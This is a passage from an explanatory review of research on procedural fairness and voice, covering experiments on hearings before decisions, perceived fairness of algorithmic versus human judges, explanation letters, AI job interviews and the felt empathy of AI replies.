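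| When participants spoke | Fairness, instrumental account | Fairness, group-value account | Fairness found | Sense of control (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | High | High | Highest | 3.26 |
| After the decision | Low | High | In between | 2.52 |
| Never | Low | Low | Lowest | 1.68 |

Each account seems to be partly right. Late speakers thought the procedure fairer than silent participants did, which the instrumental account does not predict. They also thought it less fair than early speakers did, so respect does not seem to be all that people want from a hearing.

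The early and late speakers differed in more than timing, however. The experimenter first proposed 12 schedules to the early speakers, listened to them and then lowered the goal to ten. They therefore received a concession as well as a hearing, and ten may have seemed generous compared with 12, much as a fine of 95 points seemed mild to people who knew it could have been 150. To isolate timing, the experimenter would have had to listen to some early speakers and then leave the goal unchanged.

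The comparison between late and silent participants has a different problem. Late speakers should have reported no more control than people who never spoke, but their average rating was closer to the early speakers' than to the silent group's. Some of them apparently did not believe that the goal was final. Lind and colleagues adjusted statistically for the sense of control and found that it accounted for only part of the benefit of voice. This supports the group-value account, but less firmly than it might seem, because a single rating measures a person's sense of control only roughly. Some of the benefit that remained after the adjustment was probably still due to control.

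*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites other research showing that people who speak after a decision often mistakenly think they may still affect the result. Experiments that compare speaking before a decision with speaking after it therefore cannot fully separate the effects of respect from those of influence.

The advantage of speaking before a decision also depends on the leader. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people who spoke after a decision felt worse, and were more inclined to withdraw, than people who spoke before it, but only if the leader was highly confident. Perhaps people expect more from a leader who seems able to get things done, so they mind more when they are asked for their views too late.

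### Expecting to win and feeling valued

Asking people about their chances before they know the result tests the instrumental account more directly. Hildreth, Moore and Blader did this with a creativity contest. They had 129 students list unusual uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that participants normally got to do this, but that they would write about their home town instead.

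Students who had argued their case were more confident of winning than those who had not, although half of the participants would lose however well everyone argued. They also rated the procedure as fairer, by 6.88 to 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Contrary to the instrumental account, their greater confidence did not explain the higher fairness ratings. The correlation between confidence and perceived fairness was only 0.035.

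In a second contest, with 355 participants, Hildreth and colleagues added a group who wrote about their home town without being told that anyone could argue for their ideas. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among those who had a say, 6.28 in the new group and 6.09 among those whom the experimenter had openly refused a say. Feeling valued by the experimenter partly accounted for the gap between those who had a say and those who were refused one, but not for the smaller gap between those who had a say and the new group.

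Part of what researchers call the benefit of voice may therefore be the harm done by refusing it. People who were refused a say felt less valued than people who did not know that having one was possible, although the difference in perceived fairness could easily be due to chance. A courier may mind the lack of a hearing more once she learns that couriers in another city get one.

The evidence about feeling valued also has a weakness, because participants answered those questions in the same sitting as the questions about fairness, and the two sets overlap. Someone who agrees that the experimenter cares about her well-being is likely to say that the experimenter treated her fairly, whichever impression came first. The result still mattered more than the procedure. Once participants knew whether they had won, the gap between winners and losers in how they felt about the experiment was about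 twice the gap between those given a say and those refused one.

The two accounts can both be true. In two laboratory studies, Barry and Shapiro (2000, *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?*) found that people's reasons for speaking other than influencing the outcome matter more when they have little chance of influencing it. A courier who might keep her job will judge a hearing largely by whether it can save that job, while one who has already lost hers may still want somebody to listen. A test with job-seekers compares the two accounts in AI hiring.

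### When being asked makes matters worse

If voice raises hopes, it can also lead to disappointment. The psychologist Robert Folger described a "frustration effect", in which people who have had a say react worse to a bad result than people who had none. An invitation to speak suggests to the courier that her explanation might count. When the company dismisses her anyway, she may conclude that the manager had already made up his mind and held the hearing only to make the dismissal look fair, and she may then resent the hearing as well as the dismissal.

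Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011), in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, looked for such a reaction with real money. They paired 186 students as managers and workers. Each worker could give up some of her own money to benefit the manager, under one of five schedules that set how much a given transfer would cost her. The manager and worker each chose the schedule they preferred. The manager could then pay a fee of 30 cents or $1.50 to learn the worker's choice, and made the final decision either way.

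| What the manager did | Pairs | Average transfer | Workers who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked and followed the worker's choice | 21 | $4.57 | 0% |
| Did not ask | 49 | $3.37 | 31% |
| Asked and ignored the worker's choice | 23 | $2.48 | 48% |

Being consulted did not by itself lead workers to give more. Those whose managers had consulted them gave $3.48 on average, almost the same as those whose managers had not. Of the consulted workers, 77% said they felt good about being asked, but 75% of those whose choice the manager then ignored reported negative feelings.

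The table makes the harm from ignoring workers look more certain than it is. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between $3.37 and $2.48 about 9% of the time. The managers also decided whom to ignore, and they tended to follow workers whose choices were close to their own. Many managers favoured a schedule that made fairly large transfers cheap. Workers who chose this schedule gave more than twice as much as those who chose the schedule most popular among workers, even when nobody had consulted them, so the workers whose choices were followed may have been more generous to begin with. Ignored workers also often had to pay more for a small transfer, but cost alone does not explain the difference, because Corgnet and Hernán-González found that ignored workers sacrificed less of their own money as well ($2.15, compared with $3.29).

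### Deciders with nothing to gain

People reacted quite differently when the decision-maker had no stake in the result. In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska describe an experiment in Cologne with groups of three. One participant counted the zeros on 12 screens of digits, another did the same on four, and together they earned €10. The third, who received a flat €5, had to divide the €10 between the other two "in a fair way". In some groups, the participant who had done more work could first tell the decider what division would be fair.

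Kleine and colleagues then gave this participant another €5 and asked how much of it they would pass on to the decider for each of the 21 possible divisions. Those who had not spoken gave 52 cents on average, those who had stated a fair division gave €1.05, and those who could also add a written message gave 91 cents. The difference between the last two amounts could be due to chance, so stating a figure alone seems to have increased giving as much as stating one with an argument.

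Voice did not significantly reduce generosity after any division of the money. The benefit was clear even for participants who would receive somewhat less than half, but uncertain for those who would receive less than a quarter. Participants who had spoken felt they had more influence but did not expect a larger share than those who had stayed silent, so hope of a better result does not easily explain the benefit.

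Self-interest may partly explain the contrast with the American experiment. A worker has an obvious reason to think that a manager never meant to listen if he profits from ignoring her choice, but she has no such obvious reason if the decider earns a flat fee. Bargaining experiments that Kleine and colleagues review suggest the same. In one by Ong and colleagues, people who could give their opinion to the experimenter then accepted lower offers, but people who could give it to the person making the offer held out for more.

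The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to self-interest. The Cologne participants said in advance what they would do after each division, and people may be calmer about a disappointment they only imagine. The effect of having a voice came almost entirely from women, whose gifts more than doubled when they had one. Men gave about 50 cents without a voice and 52 to 54 cents with one.

Kleine and colleagues did not plan to test for a difference between men and women, and only 39 of the participants in this role were men, so the result needs replication. It is still notable because Lind, Kanfer and Earley found their effect on fairness ratings only among men. Voice may change what men say about a procedure more than how they treat the person in charge.

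### Workers who stay or leave

Field experiments show that giving workers a chance to speak can affect how they behave at work, even after a decision has been made. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (2022), Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham studied 1,871 workers at India's largest exporter of ready-made garments. In 2016 the workers' monthly pay rose by 398 rupees (about $6), roughly a third of the rise they had expected. A few weeks later, the company invited a randomly chosen half of them to take a confidential survey about their wages, supervisors and working conditions.

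The survey lowered the probability of quitting by 20% over the following months. Since 18% of the whole sample left within five months, this would mean about four fewer departures per hundred workers. The effect was largest among the most disappointed workers, and absence followed a similar pattern. This is consistent with a review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), which argued that the effect of a fair procedure depends on how favourable the outcome is.

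The survey came too late to change the pay rise, but it was not pure late voice in Lind's sense. Workers knew the company wanted to learn about their satisfaction, and could hope for a better supervisor or a larger rise next time. They also gave their opinions to interviewers from outside the company, not to whoever had set their pay.

The opportunity to speak may matter even to people who don't use it. In a laboratory experiment with 100 students, *Action or opportunity* found that having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, while speaking did not. In *Sotto Voce*, Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2022) gave workers a way to send anonymous messages to the personnel department by mobile phone. Only 5% of them reported ever using it, yet turnover was 10% lower and absence 5% lower than among workers without it. Workers seem to value knowing that they could complain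 if they had to.

Large reviews are less informative about voice itself. *Justice at the millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) pooled 183 studies that related fairness at work to outcomes including performance and withdrawal. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) later did a review three times larger than any before it. They count openness to voice as one part of procedural justice, along with consistency, accuracy and lack of bias. Companies that listen to their staff may also be more consistent and accurate, so a link between procedural justice and performance does not show how much listening contributes.

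### When a company should ask

A company that lets software prepare dismissals would do best to hear the courier before a manager decides, provided that the manager has discretion and sometimes uses it. If the manager approves whatever the program proposes, an early hearing risks the frustration effect, particularly when the company saves money by ignoring what the courier says. Where a rule leaves no discretion, the company can still ask for her view afterwards and tell her plainly that the decision stands. In Lind's study, people who spoke after the decision knew it would not change, but they still rated the procedure fairer than people who had no chance to speak did.

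A hearing can also benefit the decision-maker more than the person heard. The Cologne participants who spoke were more generous to the decider, but they ended up with about 12% less from the division and the gift than those who stayed silent, partly because the deciders had awarded them less. A company that judged its hearings only by how content workers were afterwards would not notice such a loss.

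## A hearing before an AI judge

A hearing makes a procedure seem fairer even when the judge is a machine. Chen and colleagues found this in two vignette experiments. Americans read how a human judge or an algorithm had treated a fictional man, then rated how fair the procedure was. They rated the algorithm as less fair than the human whenever both followed the same procedure. They rated it about as fair only when it offered a hearing and an understandable decision and the human offered neither.

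### A refund, bail and a prison sentence

In September 2020, 1,710 people, a sample chosen to resemble the US population, each read one of three cases about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, Smith wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, and the dispute went to arbitration, a private alternative to court. In the second, police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asked for bail. In the third, he had waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery, and she had died of a heart attack. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter, which carried five to fifteen years in prison. Smith was denied the refund and bail, and he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

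Chen and colleagues varied three things in each case. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly accurate. Smith either had a hearing or did not, and participants who read that he had none also learned that other people sometimes got one. In a hearing with the algorithm, he made his case by "speaking to a computer that transcribes his speech for consideration by the algorithm", which could then assess his credibility and emotions. The decision was also either understandable or not. In the understandable version, the decision-maker had used a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. Participants did not see the flowchart or any reasons for the decision.

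They then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and an understandable decision added 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the refund and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but chance could easily explain the difference between these two gaps. This is surprising, because people's views of AI managers depended heavily on the task, and deciding whether a lens has a smudge takes much less moral judgement than sentencing a man for manslaughter.

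The type of case mattered more than who decided it. The human arbitrator in the refund case scored 3.59, while the algorithm that sent Smith to prison for fifteen years scored 4.42. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration itself, though the cases differed in many other ways. If they are right, a company that settles disputes with its own workers or customers may seem unfair whether it uses a person or a program.

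The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants. Ratings were 0.578 points lower, about a third of a standard deviation, when an algorithm decided instead of a person. A hearing raised ratings by 0.287 points and an understandable decision by 0.295, each offsetting about half of that drop. Who decided and whether Smith had a hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

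### What a hearing adds before each judge

These averages do not show whether a hearing helps an algorithm as much as it helps a human. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on another, as it would here if people thought it pointless to speak to a machine. The results of the second experiment fit this equation:

fairness rating = 4.592 − 0.516 × A + 0.355 × H − 0.129 × A × H

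A is 1 if the algorithm decides and 0 if a human does, and H is 1 if there is a hearing and 0 if there is not. The last term is the interaction, and it counts only when an algorithm holds a hearing. In that case, the rating is 4.592 − 0.516 + 0.355 − 0.129 = 4.302. The four possible ratings, rounded, are:

| Decision-maker | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

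The algorithm scores about half a point lower than the human when neither offers a hearing and 0.65 points lower when both do, so giving everyone a hearing does not close the gap. An algorithm that holds a hearing still scores 0.29 points lower than a human who refuses one.

The hearing added 0.36 points for the human judge and 0.23 for the algorithm. Chen and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between these benefits and conclude that people do not consider a hearing before an AI judge meaningless. This is sound, because the benefit for the algorithm was clearly above zero. But the data do not show that the two benefits are equal, and a hearing probably helps a human judge somewhat more. In the first experiment, it helped the algorithm 0.34 points less than the human, a difference that chance would produce about 8% of the time. In a weighted average of the two experiments,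 the difference was 0.17 points, which chance would produce about 5% of the time.

An understandable decision added 0.34 points for the human and 0.26 for the algorithm. If the effects of a hearing and an understandable decision simply add up, an algorithm scores about 3.95 when it offers neither and about 4.43 when it offers both. The latter nearly matches the 4.42 for a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", and a direct comparison of these two groups also showed no significant difference in fairness.

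The algorithm can offset its disadvantage only if the human judge does less. A human judge who gives a hearing and an understandable decision scores about 5.12, which puts the algorithm 0.7 points behind again. Comparing an algorithm with a human who does less is still realistic in many places, because a human hearing takes up a judge's or manager's time, while a program can hold thousands of hearings at once. A courier may have to choose between explaining herself to a program and getting no hearing at all.

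### Why people preferred the human

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often they thought the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all relevant facts and understood Smith's perspective, and whether Smith felt he had had a good opportunity to put his arguments. They used the answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect on an outcome occurs through a second factor. For example, if people consider an algorithm less fair than a human only because they think it makes more mistakes, then people who think the two are equally accurate should also consider them equally fair.

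Doubts about accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap in the bail experiment, and doubts about thoroughness for 27%. Understanding accounted for 12% and voice for 2%. Chen and colleagues infer that people prefer a human judge mainly because they expect a human to make better decisions, and that the gap could shrink or reverse where algorithms prove more accurate.

An assurance of accuracy would not be enough to close the gap in this way. The participants had read that the algorithm was accurate "to a very high degree", the same words used for the human judge, but they believed this less about the algorithm. Kim and Phillips, quoted in *Algorithms in the court*, argue that a robot would have to earn its legitimacy by showing that it can make fair decisions. That is difficult for bail, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled. It is even harder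 for sentencing, because no number of years can be shown to be correct.

The percentages are also less certain than they look, because the analysis assumes that nothing else influences both the answers about accuracy or voice and the fairness rating. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge, for example, will give it low marks on every question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that they cannot verify it, and they adjusted only for participants' trust in legal authorities. Participants also rated fairness first, so they may have chosen their later answers to fit that rating.

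The 2% for voice means that voice explains little of the difference between the ratings of the human and the algorithm. The text gave Smith the same opportunity to speak before either, so participants could have found the machine's hearing worse only by reading more into the description than it contained. Being heard still mattered, since the hearing raised the ratings of both decision-makers, but the mediation analysis did not examine why.

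A Swiss experiment gives stronger evidence that understanding matters, because it varied empathy instead of relying on participants' impressions. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, asked 793 students whether it would be permissible to use AI to decide cases in criminal courts. Both consistent rule-following and empathic understanding affected their answers. The two can conflict, as in Schenk's example of a driver who gets a parking ticket for being three minutes late because she was helping a friend find her keys. A strict rule treats her like every other late driver and ignores her reason. The lack of empathy counted most against AI among students who particularly value contact and solidarity with other people, so a population average may hide a group that no gain in accuracy would persuade.

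### Judging a stranger's hearing

The participants had no stake in Smith's case, and people who lose their own case may react differently. *When AI is Fairer Than Humans* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,880 people that varied whether participants stood to gain from a decision. Self-interest affected their judgements of how fair and moral the decision was, but less when an AI had made it than when a human had. If that holds in court, losing would lower a defendant's rating of a human judge more than of an algorithm, so the gap would be smaller than the one onlookers reported. The gap would be larger for a defendant who wins. Chao and Choi's experiments on workplace disputes are consistent with the prediction for losers, who accepted an unfavourable decision more readily from an AI than from a manager.

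Onlookers may also overrate the hearing, because they do not have to prepare for it and have no hopes of their own that could lead to Folger's frustration effect. Participants thought Smith was treated more fairly when he had spoken, even though he lost in every version, but someone in his position might have disagreed.

Another weakness of the design works in the opposite direction. The text described the hearing in a few sentences, and about one participant in five could not correctly recall whether Smith had had one. Including these participants dilutes the comparison, so the benefit of a hearing was probably greater than 0.29 points among people who had taken in the text. Nearly nine in ten recalled correctly whether the decision was understandable.

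The machine's hearing was also minimal. The computer turned Smith's speech into text, and the algorithm took the text into account. It did not ask him what he meant, put the prosecutor's argument to him or show that it had understood his point. The description of the human hearing did not include such an exchange either, but most people know what a hearing before a human judge involves and could imagine the exchange. In 2020 and 2021, few people had talked to a program that could reply sensibly. The experiments may therefore understate how much a hearing before a current language model would add. But the claim that the algorithm would judge Smith's emotions may have made it sound more capable than it was, or merely intrusive.

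### Has the gap survived better machines?

The gap has persisted even as AI has improved. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people rated a legal decision after reading that it came from a human, an AI or both together. They rated the procedure and the judge's treatment of the people involved as significantly less fair when they believed that an AI had decided alone. Only the stated source varied, so the label alone was enough to produce the difference.

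*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found the gap again in two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. Adding a nominal human reviewer therefore improved perceived fairness more than adding a hearing had in the earlier experiments, which is worrying if the human barely looks at the file.

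The gap was significantly smaller among Black American participants than among white ones, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the announcement of a seminar on this research. One possible reason is that people who expect less from human judges have less to lose from an AI judge. Human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

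*Algorithms in the court* cites research by Yalcin and colleagues in which people similarly trusted human judges more than algorithms. Their paper, *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, describes an experiment by Ayelet Sela on software that settles disputes online. People thought the procedure was fair when the software acted as a mediator, who helps the parties agree but cannot impose an outcome, and unfair when it acted as an arbitrator, who decides the outcome.

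### Letters that give reasons

Giving reasons for a decision can narrow the fairness gap more than a hearing did. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 Germans rate official decisions in three invented cases. An Afghan asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre near their home, and a business psychology graduate had applied for a master's course in psychology. Each participant saw three decision letters, either all signed by an official or all labelled as fully automated decisions.

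The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The shortest said only that no place was available for the mother's child. Another added the empty statement that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations. A third explained the general rule, which takes account of capacity, distance and the date the child needs a place. The two most detailed letters applied this rule to her case. One said she had received no offer because the centres she had named were full, and the other said she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

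The table pools all three cases and shows how fair participants found each kind of letter compared with a human decision without reasons. The ratings combine the fairness of the decision and of the treatment, again on a seven-point scale, and are adjusted for age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons in the letter | Human | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
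| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Why the rule led to this result | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

Here, an explanation of why the rule led to the result clearly helped automated decisions more than human ones. It added 1.21 points to an automated decision and 0.82 to a human one, and the 0.39-point difference closed about two-thirds of the gap between them. An automated decision with individual reasons also scored well above a human decision without any. In the bail experiment, by contrast, the algorithm needed both a hearing and an understandable decision to match a human who offered neither.

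Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia told participants that the decision was easy to follow, whereas Henning and Langenbach showed them an explanation, which may be why the benefit was so much larger. An individual explanation also counters the suspicion that a program overlooks a person's particular circumstances. People may take it for granted that an official has looked at the file, but want evidence that a program has. The university case fits this idea, since the empty reference to regulations worked as well as individual reasons when a human had decided, but not when a program had.

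With individual reasons, the remaining gap was under a tenth of a point for the university and about 0.2 for the asylum seeker, neither distinguishable from zero. For daycare it was still 0.26 to 0.36 points. In that case, participants also thought it fairer to tell the mother that the centres were full than that she could have got a place further away. The second letter is more useful to her because she can learn from it what to do next time, but it may also sound as if she were entirely to blame.

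Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves so that the same words could come from a person or a program. It might not be possible to explain a real system's decision both briefly and truthfully, particularly if the system weighs hundreds of factors. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that designers could offer soothing but false explanations. Participants in these experiments could not have told whether an explanation was true, and a rejected applicant usually can't either.

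### Whether the machine can be persuaded

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that a court's judgment differs from other ways of settling disputes in that the person affected can take part by presenting evidence and reasons. On his view, a hearing before a machine that cannot respond to reasons is not a hearing, even if it seems fair to onlookers. In 2022, Chen and colleagues still cited tests in which adding a few irrelevant sentences cut the accuracy of reading programs from over 75% to 7%.

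Language models have since become much better at following a legal argument. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and disregarded how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant but had influenced the judges.

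A defendant who spoke to the federal judges could win by having the better argument or by being likeable, but only the argument would have helped with GPT-4o. That is closer to what the law demands, and it protects defendants who make a poor impression, but it may feel colder to someone who wants the judge to know what the past two years have been like. Mercy also has a legitimate place in some decisions, such as sentencing, where the judge was supposed to consider whether Smith had acted under great personal stress.

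A model can also be too easy to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models respond to legal arguments of different quality, points out that judges are bad if they never change their minds or if they always agree with the latest or most skilful speaker. A hearing before an easily persuaded model would have great instrumental value for people with good lawyers and might harm everyone else. Fairness ratings would not reveal the problem, because each side would have had its say.

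One system already in use lets the parties check whether the machine has understood them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes where both sides agree to use it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and limited it to cases decided on documents alone, so it does not have to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. The program summarises each side's claims, which the parties review and can correct. A human arbitrator then validates the whole analysis, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025).

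The association says in *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that helping parties to feel heard became the centre of the project. This is a provider's description of its own service, but the design improves on the hearing in the bail experiment. A transcript shows only that the machine recorded the speaker's words, while a summary lets her check whether her point was represented accurately and correct it if it was not.

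A delivery platform could copy this at little cost. Before it closed a courier's account, a program could summarise her explanation for the late deliveries, ask her whether the summary was right and then give reasons that dealt with her explanation. Onlookers would probably consider that at least as fair as a dismissal by a manager who neither listened nor gave reasons. But the platform could also do it just for appearances. Chen and colleagues warn that designers might add long hearings that never affect the result. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the program's provisional decisions with its final ones and counting how often a good explanation saved an account.

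## Feeling heard by a machine

When a courier says her company heard her, she could mean that she felt able to speak freely, that somebody understood her, that the company respected her enough to care what she thought, or that her words influenced the result. A good manager can provide all four in one conversation, but a program may provide some without the others. Studies of human decision-makers have mostly tried to separate only respect from influence.

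### An AI interviewer and a human decision

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied an arrangement in which a machine listened to applicants and a person made every decision, the reverse of the usual arrangement with a human in the loop. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to three groups. An AI voice agent was to interview 40,103 applicants, a human recruiter was to interview 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two.

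The AI, called Anna, followed the same guide as the recruiters. It first told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide. It then asked about shifts, career goals and past jobs, adapted its follow-up questions to the answers, and let applicants ask questions at the end. After the interview, applicants took tests of English and reasoning. A recruiter used the recording, transcript and test results to decide whether to make an offer.

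| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still had the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

With the AI, job offers were 12% more common, job starts 18% more common, and one-month retention 17% higher. For every thousand applicants, that meant about ten more offers and eight more people still employed after a month. With groups this large, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the firm's recruiters, 48% had predicted lower retention with the AI and 61% had predicted poorer interviews.

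The gain in retention came entirely from more people starting work. Of those who started, 82% were still there a month later, whether the AI or a person had interviewed them. The newer version of the paper, by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of those hired.

Applicants rated interviews with the AI and with recruiters similarly. On a ten-point scale, their willingness to recommend the firm to a friend averaged 8.97 after an interview with the AI and 8.84 after one with a recruiter. They also gave similar ratings for fairness and for how much the interviewer valued their time, the survey's closest measure of respect. However, they found the AI less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% (only 22 people) of those interviewed by a recruiter.

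These ratings are probably slightly too favorable to the AI. Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey, and those who disliked the AI may have been less likely to respond. Among the AI interviews with transcripts, 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults spoiled another 7%. The human interviews were also a modest standard to compare the AI against. They were structured conversations of 10 to 20 minutes, and 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications, about 1,400 each in three months.

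The applicants also knew that a person would make the decision, which may have made the AI interview seem fairer, as a human's final say did in the experiments on AI judges. No group of applicants had an AI that both interviewed them and made the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that earlier studies of highly automated interviews did find differences in perceived fairness and control, and that researchers considered two-way communication a possible reason. Anna's ability to respond to answers may therefore have helped too.

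### Why most applicants chose the AI

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Jabarian and Henkel think convenience was a major reason, because the AI could interview applicants whenever they liked, even straight after the invitation. The procedure may also have favoured the AI. If applicants did not answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. The easiest option at that point was to continue with the AI.

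Convenience and the phone call do not fully explain the preference for the AI. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre in person, where a recruiter asked them which interviewer they wanted, 69% still chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Of the people with a positive view of AI's effect on their working lives, 77% chose it, as did 65% of those with a negative view.

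Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on both the English and reasoning tests than those who chose a recruiter. Perhaps people who doubt their English find it less embarrassing to make mistakes in front of a program, though Jabarian and Henkel did not ask applicants about embarrassment. If so, the main benefit of a machine would be that it helps applicants speak freely.

### How much the interview counted

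To influence a decision, applicants have to say something in the interview that the recruiter then takes into account. The AI was good at getting people to talk. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters more often ended interviews early because an applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's results to "controlled variance", meaning that it interviewed more consistently but still responded to what each person said.

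Recruiters gave the AI's interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3 and their own 1.90. The difference came entirely from recruiters giving the lowest score to fewer of the people the AI interviewed. A fuller interview may give a weak candidate more chances to show something useful, but recruiters may also be more lenient when they did not conduct the interview themselves.

However, recruiters relied less on interview scores when the AI had conducted the interview. After adjustment for other differences, applicants who came in person had a 10 percentage point higher chance of an offer for each standard deviation increase in their score if a recruiter had interviewed them, and a 7 point higher chance if the AI had. Recruiters gave more weight to the English test after AI interviews. This shift was much larger among recruiters who said interviews mattered more to them than tests. Applicants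 interviewed by the AI received more offers, although how they came across in the interview seems to have counted for less.

Applicants also asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel count this in the AI's favour, because applicants who asked human recruiters more questions were less likely to get an offer. But an applicant may also want to use the conversation to ask about the night shifts. An interviewer that gets long answers and few questions collects information well, but that is only part of hearing someone out.

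### Replies to people describing their troubles

Understanding and respect are easier to study when there is no decision to influence. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people online to describe a complicated situation in their lives, such as losing a job. Either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply meant to make the person feel understood. The researchers then told each person, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from a human or from an AI, so that they could measure the effect of the words separately from that of the supposed author.

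A Korean course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("practice in experiments and statistical analysis"), reruns the analysis on the data from 455 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, people felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the humans' (5.74 and 5.17), and less heard when the label said "AI" than when it said "human" (5.13 and 5.81). Neither effect depended on the other, so the averages for the four combinations were roughly these:

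| Who wrote the reply | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Human | 5.5 | 4.8 |

When replies were labelled truthfully, people felt about equally heard by the AI (5.4) and the human (5.5). The AI wrote better replies, but people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from an AI. Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that these two effects essentially cancel each other out. Some participants felt uneasy when they learned that an empathetic reply came from an AI, though people with a positive view of AI penalised it less.

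The label lowered some ratings much more than others. Participants' rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said fell by only 0.32 points, while their sense that the responder understood them fell by 0.70 and their feeling of connection by 0.93. People can thus accept that a reply describes their trouble correctly and still doubt that anyone has understood it. If a platform asks a courier to check a summary of her explanation, she may confirm that every line is right and still not feel heard.

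The human replies came from untrained strangers, who tended to give more practical advice. The AI mostly offered emotional support, which did more to make people feel heard. A courier who is about to lose her account might prefer the practical advice. Nobody in the experiment had any power over the situations participants described, so the results show how to comfort people but are little help in working out how to hear a complaint.

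### Later studies of labelled empathy

Larger studies have found the same preference for a human author. In nine studies, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave 6,282 people AI-written replies and told them that the author was either a human or an AI. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports that people felt more comfort and less annoyance when they believed a human had replied. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply. The preference was stronger for replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care than for those that only showed understanding.

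That pattern makes sense if people want to know that they matter to somebody. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that support is effective when it comes from someone who can feel, care and be invested in a relationship, and people see AI as unable to do these things. The pattern also fits Lind and Tyler's group-value account, since a program isn't a member of any group and has no standing of its own to give. A program might still convey the respect of the company that uses it, much as a robot can have authority because it represents a university, but none of these studies tested that. Couriers might equally conclude that the company didn't think they were worth a manager's time.

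*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), reports four studies in which people chose whether a human or an AI would respond to a situation, then read a reply that really came from the chosen source. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet the AI's replies made them feel more heard. On a seven-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.84 points higher when student research assistants wrote the human replies, but only 0.21 points higher when crisis responders and other people selected for their empathy wrote them.

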